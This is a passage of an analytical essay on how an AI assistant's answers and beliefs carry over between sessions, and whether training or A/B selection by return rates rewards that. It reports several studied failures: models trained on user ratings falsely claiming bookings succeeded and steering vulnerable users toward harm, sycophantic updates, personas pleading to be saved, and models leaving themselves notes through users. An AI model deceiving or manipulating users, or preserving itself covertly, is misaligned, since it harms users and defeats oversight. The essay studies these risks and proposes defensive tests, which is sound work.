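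Cooperating costs half a point now and adds a whole point in the next round. An agent that always cooperates therefore averages 0, while one that always defects averages −½. With γ again standing for the weight on later rewards, cooperating pays only when

−½ + γ > 0

so γ has to be above ½. The researchers set it to zero, which should make the agent defect. A learner that cooperates fails the test, because it has found a benefit that was supposed to stay hidden.

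Simple learners passed the test. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. It compared learners only on their reward in the last round of each interval. Many learners now failed by cooperating, although the learning rule inside each one still did not account for future reward. A learner that had cooperated in the second-to-last round began the last one with an extra point, so the outer loop was more likely to copy it. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. The same pattern appeared in a prediction task where a deliberately bad guess made the next round easier.

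Some learners failed even without an outer loop. Q-learning, a method that here kept a running average of what each move had earned, settled on mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round, so its average for cooperating includes many rounds that began with the extra point. This happened only with a starting set-up that the researchers chose to encourage it, but it shows that setting γ to zero doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour.

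### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. When a learner cooperates, the extra point then goes to the next learner in that environment, and helping a competitor makes the outer loop less likely to copy the learner that cooperated. In the game, swapping lowered cooperation to near the level of the simple learners, although cooperation still reached 20% in populations of ten with the shortest interval. With swapping, none of the 30 Q-learning runs ended with the learner mostly cooperating.

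The remedy didn't work in a simulated news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Seeing an article increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the site more. The outer loop made the recommenders accurate sooner, but they also changed readers' interests faster and further. Swapping recommenders between copies of the site did not noticeably slow these changes. The researchers attribute this to readers' interests having drifted differently in each copy, so that a recommender that suited one copy no longer suited the next.

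An assistant's users differ from one another too, but the more basic difficulty is that the same model usually serves all of them. Swapping works by making learners compete. If the same weights generate the replies to the tenant on Monday and on Friday, no competitor receives the benefit.

Swapping could still help in an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions of a model to different users and compares the results. Suppose versions A and B each serve 1,000 people on Monday, and 600 of A's users and 500 of B's return on Tuesday. If everyone keeps the same version, A has 100 more users than B on Tuesday. If the company instead picks a version at random for each session, each version gets about 550 of the returning users, and the count no longer shows A's advantage.

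But the company could easily look up who had used version A on Monday, and it would want to, because it can't otherwise learn which version brings people back. Once one version serves everyone, comparing this quarter's return rate with last quarter's also credits the model for its effects on users. Swapping would therefore hide the incentive only from a company willing to stop measuring how its models affect return rates.

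### Three training signals

Whether training reaches past the end of a session depends on what the company measures and which behaviour gets the credit.

| Signal | What gets the credit | Does it cross the session boundary? |
|---|---|---|
| A rating of one answer | That answer | No, apart from one possible leak |
| A rating after days of use | All the answers from those days | Yes |
| Return rates in a comparison of two versions | Everything the winning version does | Yes |

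OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the first kind, in which reinforcement learning scores each response on several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. Scoring a response this way doesn't require knowing what the user did next.

The possible leak resembles the one in Q-learning. Suppose a model flatters the tenant on Monday and Friday, and Monday's flattery makes her rate answers more generously. Training then credits Friday's flattery for the effect of Monday's. Comparing several answers to the same Friday prompt would prevent this, because her mood would be the same for all of them. Thumbs-up ratings usually cover one answer at a time, so they don't allow this comparison. Nobody seems to have tested whether the leak is large enough to matter in an assistant.

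A rating given after days of use covers several sessions by design. If the app asked the tenant on Sunday how helpful it had been that week, and training applied her score to every answer since Monday, the incentivized episode would last a week. Training would reward Monday's answer for any effect on her that raised Sunday's score. The answer might raise it by giving a correct diagnosis, or by making her so sure of a wrong one that she was pleased with everything that followed.

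Developers can compare whole versions of an assistant by return rate without scoring individual answers. Suppose one version tells people like the tenant to have the gutter checked. A roofer fixes it, and they have no more questions about damp. Another version blames condensation, and they come back to ask about dehumidifiers, drying times and mould. The second version has a higher return rate even though its diagnosis is worse. People also return because advice worked, and developers can't tell the two cases apart from the return rate alone.

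### What users' ratings can teach

A model can learn to manipulate people from ratings given within individual conversations. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in conversations of one or two turns. In one setting, the model had to book tickets with a tool that failed, and simulated users tended to give bad ratings when it admitted the failure. It learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip with questions such as "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?"

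In another setting, closer to the user channel, simulated users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, then made a choice and continued the conversation. Those who chose the harmful option had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to choose the harmful option and so raised its later ratings. This happened within single conversations, but a reward that covered several sessions could strengthen the same behaviour across them.

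The researchers admit that this second setting is unrealistic, and real users may not rate answers as these simulated ones did. But in a setting modelled on therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users who rewarded it for doing so, even when they made up only 2% of all users. It recognised them from background details suggesting that they were gullible or dependent, and it treated everyone else normally. Adding safety examples to the training did little to reduce the harm. Using another model to filter out problematic conversations worked somewhat better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

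There is also evidence that flattery makes people want to come back. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o, one told to treat the person's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified. People who got the agreeable version rated its answers 9% higher. They also rated themselves 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions, a difference of about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. An experiment with 804 people who read about made-up conflicts produced the same percentages.

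These people said whether they intended to return, but nobody checked whether they did. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect, because the other version was told to find fault. A balanced assistant might lose fewer users to a flattering one. In the journal version, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) added a third experiment and warned of a feedback loop in which training and engagement metrics both reinforce sycophancy.

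If flattery raises both ratings and how often users return, a company could end up with a flattering model by training only on ratings of individual answers, and users would return more often as a side effect. So finding that a model flatters users and that they come back doesn't establish that training rewarded it for bringing them back.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

An update to ChatGPT shows how both kinds of signal can operate in one product. OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

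OpenAI said the update combined several changes that had each looked good separately, including changes to how OpenAI used feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This part of the explanation doesn't require training to reward the assistant for anything that happens after the current session.

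OpenAI decided to release the update afterwards. It tests promising versions on a small number of users and compares ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". The update did well on these measures and on most automated tests, but none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy specifically. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision.

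Journalists put more weight on return rates. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which found that a version called "HH" internally became the favourite in A/B tests because its users came back more often. The team in charge of the model's tone warned that it was too sycophantic, but management approved it. Daily and weekly return rates had reportedly become the main measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. The investigation, *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, also ran in Khaleej Times and draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous.

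The two accounts are compatible because "usage patterns" could include return rates, although OpenAI doesn't say how much weight it gave them. If the reporting is right, the company chose a version partly for what users did after their sessions ended, which is an example of the third signal. That choice isn't evidence that earlier training rewarded answers for bringing users back. The choice alone also can't explain GPT-4o's sycophancy, since The Decoder reports that the March version OpenAI restored had similar problems.

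### Why the remedy also looks past the session

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It says OpenAI will change how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This is a sensible response to flattery, since the tenant may like a confident diagnosis on Monday and resent it a month later when the wall is still wet. Williams and colleagues also list short-sighted ratings among the reasons training on feedback goes wrong, and Cheng and colleagues want training to take account of longer-term benefits.

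A company can measure long-term satisfaction only by waiting, and by then the user has had other sessions. If it credits earlier answers with the result, the incentivized episode grows from one answer to weeks or months. Training then rewards advice that turns out to be right, but also anything that makes the user easier to satisfy later, such as lower expectations or the habit of asking the assistant before anyone else. A month-long satisfaction score can't distinguish between these unless someone also checks whether the advice was right.

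The company could also predict long-term satisfaction, for example with a second model trained on past users' later ratings, and use the prediction to score each answer immediately. Carlsmith leaves predictions out of his definition of the incentivized episode because the predicted consequences haven't happened when the weights change. He also points out that good predictions could produce almost the same updates as the real consequences would. By his definition, the training would be myopic even though it rewarded answers for looking like those that had satisfied people a month later.

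OpenAI doesn't say in its account whether it would use delayed scores, predictions or longer A/B tests. All three would favour answers with good effects in later sessions, including effects that occur through what the user brings back to the assistant.

### Company practice after the update

In May 2025, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour could block a release even when A/B tests looked good. This gives the company a way to reject a version that raises return rates for the wrong reasons.

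OpenAI was still under pressure to bring people back. According to The Decoder, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition in October 2025, and the company aimed to increase daily users by 5% before the end of the year. GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users emotionally, and that month OpenAI brought back customisable personalities and a warmer tone. A target for daily users gives the people choosing between versions a reason to prefer one that users return to, though it isn't a training reward.

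OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, even though some users kept returning to it. This is weak evidence that the company had stopped caring whether users came back, because few people still relied on the model. Fortune (2026) reports that 0.1% of users still used it daily, which it estimates to be about 100,000 people. A group that small would hardly change ChatGPT's overall return rate.

In March 2026, Cheng and colleagues still thought developers had little reason to reduce sycophancy, because users prefer it and it drives engagement. None of these accounts shows how much weight OpenAI or its competitors were giving return rates by late 2026 when they chose between versions.

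### How hard selection can push

The argument that ordinary training doesn't teach an assistant to use the user channel depends on each answer being rewarded separately. Policy gradients don't credit Monday's answer with Friday's rating, so training would discourage an answer that gave up some of Monday's reward to improve Friday's session. Krueger and colleagues found that their simple learners behaved as this argument predicts. But they stress that a learner with no incentive to change people's preferences may still change them by accident, as Monday's diagnosis changed what the tenant shopped for.

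Selection between versions weakens this case, because it can favour a version for its effects on later sessions even if every reward during training was myopic. How much this matters depends on how strong the selection is. Carlsmith expects such outer loops to apply much less optimization pressure than weight updates do. In Krueger and colleagues' game, the incentive appeared when the outer loop compared many learners at short intervals. A company that tests a few versions several times a year compares far fewer, much less often.

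Suppose a developer picks the best of eight versions of an assistant five times a year. Each choice supplies at most 3 bits of information, or 15 bits a year. That could be enough to make the assistant warmer or more inclined to end with a question, but it is far too little to build a detailed strategy for getting users to carry information between sessions from random variation alone.

However, engineers don't vary the versions at random. If they know that the company values return rates, they can design versions to raise them, and may achieve in one attempt what random variation would take years to produce. A warmer tone is an obvious thing to try. If the company also trained a model to predict returns and used its predictions to reward answers, the pressure to raise return rates would apply to every answer instead of a few versions a year.

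Some GPT-4o personas asked users to save them. Training on per-answer ratings would reinforce such a plea only if the user liked reading it. Comparing model versions by how often users return could favour one that made more of these pleas, provided the pleas brought back enough people to affect the average. Lopez's rough estimate of the number of cases suggests they didn't. Agreeableness affects far more conversations, so selection by return rates is much more likely to have favoured agreeableness and produced the pleas as a by-product.

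## Ways to limit carry-over, and what they cost

An assistant's answers will reach later sessions whether or not training rewards the assistant for this. A company or a user can limit the carry-over when the assistant writes an answer, when the user saves it, or when she brings it into a later session. Each measure has a drawback, because good advice carries over in the same ways as mistakes.

### When the assistant writes

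The tenant's letter to her landlord was too sure about condensation because she pasted only two paragraphs, and the possibility of a leaking gutter came further down. The doubt would have survived if the assistant had put it in the same sentence as the diagnosis: "This is probably condensation, though a patch that spreads after rain can also mean a leaking gutter." But an assistant can mark only the guesses it recognises as guesses, and a later summary may still drop the caveat.

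Caveats also make answers slower to read. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update to GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 reduced both unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing". One well-placed doubt fits both aims, but training a model to hedge less will probably remove some useful hedges too.

For standing text, the assistant could add a date and a reason to each line, such as "prefer cheap repairs (money is tight this March)". This seems necessary because Panthi and colleagues mention related work of their own in which models that turned users' statements into stored notes often dropped the cue that an activity was still going on. But the additions take up space. If each is 60 characters long, ten of them use 40% of the 1,500 characters that ChatGPT's free plan allows. A date also helps only if someone acts on it, or if the model has access to today's date and detects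 that March has passed.

An assistant could also avoid writing text meant to bind later sessions. Suppose the tenant asks for instructions about her flat, and the draft ends with two lines she didn't ask for: "treat the diagnosis above as settled" and "offer to update these instructions after every chat". The first would keep later sessions from reopening the question, and the second would lead them to keep renewing the text. A rule against such unrequested lines would also cover the personas that asked users to save them, but it would not cover ordinary advice that people save of their own accord. Applied strictly, it would also stop the assistant from suggesting that the tenant keep a useful checklist.

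### Company rules on engagement and reliance

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rules for model behavior, bars an assistant from steering users to serve its own agenda. The October 2025 version lists psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts and selective emphasis as forms of steering. It also bars the assistant from pursuing revenue for OpenAI or its own preservation as a goal. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, and the approved answer is that the free plan may be enough. A section new to that version rules out any relationship with the assistant that undermines the user's capacity or desire for relationships with other people.

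OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's intention to optimise responses for users' benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Deciding which time is non-beneficial is the hard part, since return rates alone can't show it.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should not foster excessive engagement or reliance on itself when this isn't in the person's genuine interest. It accepts reliance that a person "would endorse on reflection". For instance, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about their having other support too.

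The tenant would presumably endorse relying on the surveyor prompt but not buying a dehumidifier for a leaking gutter. Yet neither company's rules would have prevented Monday's answer, which was an honest mistake. The rules on steering and engagement mostly concern what an assistant is trying to achieve, and a wrong diagnosis can carry over without the assistant intending it. The rules apply more directly to a persona's plea to be saved, though the plea may only be part of the character.

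To judge whether someone relies on it too much, an assistant also needs information that a stateless session lacks. If the tenant asked for reassurance about the wall every night for a month, each session would contain only one worried question. With memory on, the assistant might notice the pattern. Turning memory off therefore limits one kind of carry-over but makes excessive reliance harder to detect.

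Both companies present these documents as statements of intent. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec, and Askell and colleagues warn that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. The Spec covers the model but not product features such as custom instructions and memory.

### When the user stores

Saved instructions could expire. OpenAI already wants a similar limit for agents, whose agreed scope of work must include a timer. When the time runs out, the agent stops until the user confirms a new scope.

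For custom instructions, the mildest version would be a reminder to review them. Suppose the tenant gets one every month and has a chance *q* of spotting a particular wrong line each time. The line then lasts 1/*q* months on average, or two months if *q* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.1. More frequent reminders may not help. OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm trivial actions could make them confirm everything out of habit. If weekly reminders made the tenant so careless that *q* fell from 0.1 to 0.02, a wrong line would last about 50 weeks on average, slightly longer than the ten months with monthly reminders.

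A stricter version would delete any line she didn't renew. This would remove wrong lines even if she never read them, but if one line in ten is wrong, missing the deadline would also delete nine good lines for each wrong one. She might then wonder why the answers had become long and technical again. Fewer good lines would be lost if the period depended on the kind of line. "The flat has a condensation problem" could lapse after a month, while "use plain words" could stay for years.

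People can also correct stored text more easily if they know when it affects an answer. In May 2026, OpenAI announced "memory sources", a control that shows users some of the context behind a personalised answer, such as saved memories or past chats. Axios reported that users can also delete or correct outdated memories. If "condensation" is listed, the tenant can remove it before it affects another answer, but she will still believe the diagnosis and may repeat it in her next question. Because the control shows only part of the context, she might also wrongly conclude that the assistant reached the diagnosis afresh if it isn't listed.

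### When the user brings text back

Under OpenAI's rules, pasting can turn an assistant's suggestion into a user's instruction. The Spec gives each piece of text a level of authority according to where it comes from:

| How the old answer reaches the model | Authority of any instructions in it |
|---|---|
| As the assistant's own earlier message in the same chat | None |
| Pasted into a new chat without quotation marks | The user's, unless the model infers that the text came from elsewhere |
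| Pasted in quotation marks | None, unless the user tells the model to follow it |
| In an attached file | None, unless the user tells the model to follow it |

OpenAI wants the model to ask before doing anything that could have serious consequences if it can't tell where an instruction came from. Askell and colleagues want Claude to treat instructions inside a shared document or email as information rather than commands.

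Quotation marks are therefore an easy way to keep the model from treating an old note as instructions. But the model may accept a claim such as "the cause is condensation" just as readily with quotation marks as without them.

Labeling the text with its source might help with claims. The tenant could write above the pasted paragraphs, "An AI wrote this from my description, and nobody has inspected the wall." Panthi and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which labels describing a passage's role strongly changed how much of it models adopted. This suggests a label would make some difference, but it doesn't show that this one would make a model suitably cautious. They also cite evidence that a text's style can override cues to its source, so a diagnosis in a surveyor's confident tone might still persuade a model that knows an AI wrote it.

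To test the label, a researcher could give a model the same request with 100 correct and 100 incorrect diagnoses, labelled as coming from an AI, a surveyor or the user, or not labelled at all. The researcher would count how often the model repeats a wrong diagnosis and how often it rejects a right one. Both counts matter because a label that made the model doubt everything would also make it reject the tenant's correct diagnoses.

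Companies could add such labels automatically. Claude Code's chat box in VS Code already marks long pastes but doesn't show who wrote them. To mark a paste as model-written, the software would have to compare it with the user's old transcripts, and users who have switched memory off may not want that. The comparison would also miss paraphrases and text from another company's assistant. Panthi and colleagues note that messages sent through programming interfaces, agents or dictation have no record of pasting.

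Beliefs arrive without any text to label, so the assistant has to question them. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified in the Spec how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its release notes. This could help with "why is my condensation worse in winter?" It would probably not help with the request for a dehumidifier, which states no premise. The assistant could ask why she wants one, but most people would find the question a nuisance. Three months earlier, according to Axios, OpenAI had released a default model that asks fewer unnecessary follow-up questions when people want casual advice.

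### Starting again from the facts

The tenant can also leave out Monday's answer and ask again from the original facts. If she retypes them, her belief may still affect which ones she includes. Someone who is sure the problem is condensation could easily leave out the rain as irrelevant. Copying Monday's question word for word avoids this, if she kept it and it included the important details. Either way, she loses whatever was useful in the first answer and has to spend time going through the problem again.

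A second answer from a clean session is less reassuring than it seems, because the same model tends to repeat its mistakes. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the cause is condensation and a 40% chance that it is the gutter. Suppose also that the assistant blames condensation 95% of the time when that is right and 80% of the time when the gutter is at fault. After two sessions that both blame condensation, the odds in its favour are

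(0.60 / 0.40) × (0.95 / 0.80) × (0.95 / 0.80) ≈ 2.1

or about 68%, up from 60% before she asked anyone. If the second session blames the gutter instead, the chance of condensation falls to 31%.

Disagreement is therefore much more informative than agreement, but it is also rare, because with these numbers a second session would miss a leaking gutter four times in five. Even that estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that, for a given cause, the two sessions make mistakes independently. Another company's assistant would help to the extent that it makes different mistakes, and a roofer who looks at the gutter would help more.

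### What switching off memory leaves open

Switching off explicit memory does not close any of these routes. The tenant has had it off from the start and has still brought a pasted answer, a saved prompt, installed instructions and a belief about the wall into later sessions.

A neighbour with the same damp patch might leave memory on. On Monday she also mentions that it spreads after rain. On Tuesday she opens a new chat and types "write to my landlord about the damp". She has no reason to paste anything, because memory supplies the background, possibly including the rain. The tenant, with memory off, has to supply the background herself, and the quickest way is to paste the answer, which doesn't mention the rain. Switching memory off means she selects what to carry over instead of leaving that to the software, and in this case her selection is worse.

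With memory on, the software might have stored "user has condensation" and inserted it into the tenant's chats for months, whereas her paste affects one chat and she can see exactly what it contains. She still has a good reason to switch memory off if she wants to control what the assistant knows, but she can't rely on that to keep sessions separate.

No study cited here compares how much people paste with memory on and off, so it is unclear whether people in general paste more with it off. According to Axios, OpenAI says that drawing on past context means users won't have to repeat themselves as often, which suggests that people repeat themselves more without memory. A company could measure the difference in pasting by randomly assigning the setting among willing users and counting the passages from earlier answers that appear in their new chats.

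### Warnings and friction

To limit the carry-over of beliefs and habits, a company can try to warn users or slow them down, but the evidence on whether this works is mostly indirect. In the experiment on perceived political bias, distrust made ChatGPT less persuasive when it was correcting misconceptions, so it helped people stay wrong. A general warning that "AI can make mistakes" might have the same fault, since it gives users no way to tell which answers to doubt.

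Telling people that an answer came from an AI could even make them more likely to accept it. Glickman and Sharot's participants deferred to human answers far more often when they thought the answers came from an AI. That was a quick visual task, though, and people may react differently to advice about a wall.

There is better evidence for specific corrections, such as those in Costello, Pelrine and colleagues' second conversations, but a stateless assistant has no record of what it needs to correct.

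OpenAI has also tried to discourage emotional reliance, which it defines as unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT that could replace real-world support or interfere with daily life. According to Search Engine Journal, the company reports that its October 2025 update to GPT-5 led to 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. The figures come from OpenAI's own evaluations and clinicians' reviews of the model's responses, so they don't show whether users became less reliant.

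There is less evidence on friction. Liu, Zhou and colleagues found that people who caught more of a chatbot's errors often edited the text after pasting it. This may be because careful people do both, in which case forcing everyone to edit would achieve little. For habits of phrasing, Zhu and colleagues propose a gentler approach, which is to show new users several ways to ask. Researchers could test it by showing the examples to a random half of new users.

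### Users' rights and safety claims

People disagree about whether anyone should close the user channel. One view is that carry-over is mostly what users want and have a right to. The tenant asked for the diagnosis so that she could act on it later, and advice that had no effect after the chat closed would be useless to her. Askell and colleagues list respect for users' right to make decisions about their own lives among the things Claude should attend to, and OpenAI aims to maximise users' autonomy. A company that blocked pasted answers would also be intruding for little benefit, since the tenant could retype or reword them.

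The opposing view is based on safety. If users carry a model's notes from one session to the next, the model can leave itself information without any memory feature. Salem and colleagues showed that models can be made to do this in text that someone later feeds back. A developer might argue that a model can't carry out a plan over many sessions because it forgets everything between them, but this assumes that users never bring text back. Nobody knows how often ordinary users do, but the argument fails if even some of them do.

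The safety argument refutes the claim that nothing from one session can affect another. Restricting pasting wouldn't make that claim true, because users would still return with beliefs from earlier sessions. But the narrower claim, that training gives a model no credit for what happens in later sessions, can still be true even if every user pastes every day, as long as the company scores each session separately and doesn't use return rates to choose between versions.

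The narrower claim leaves one danger, which is that a model could acquire long-term goals that training never specifically rewarded, as Carlsmith's coin-collecting example shows, and use the channel to pursue them. Developers can look for this without restricting anyone. They could have a model write handoff notes for hundreds of tasks, give a fresh session either the model's note or a plain list of the same facts, and check whether sessions with the model's notes pursue anything the user didn't ask for.
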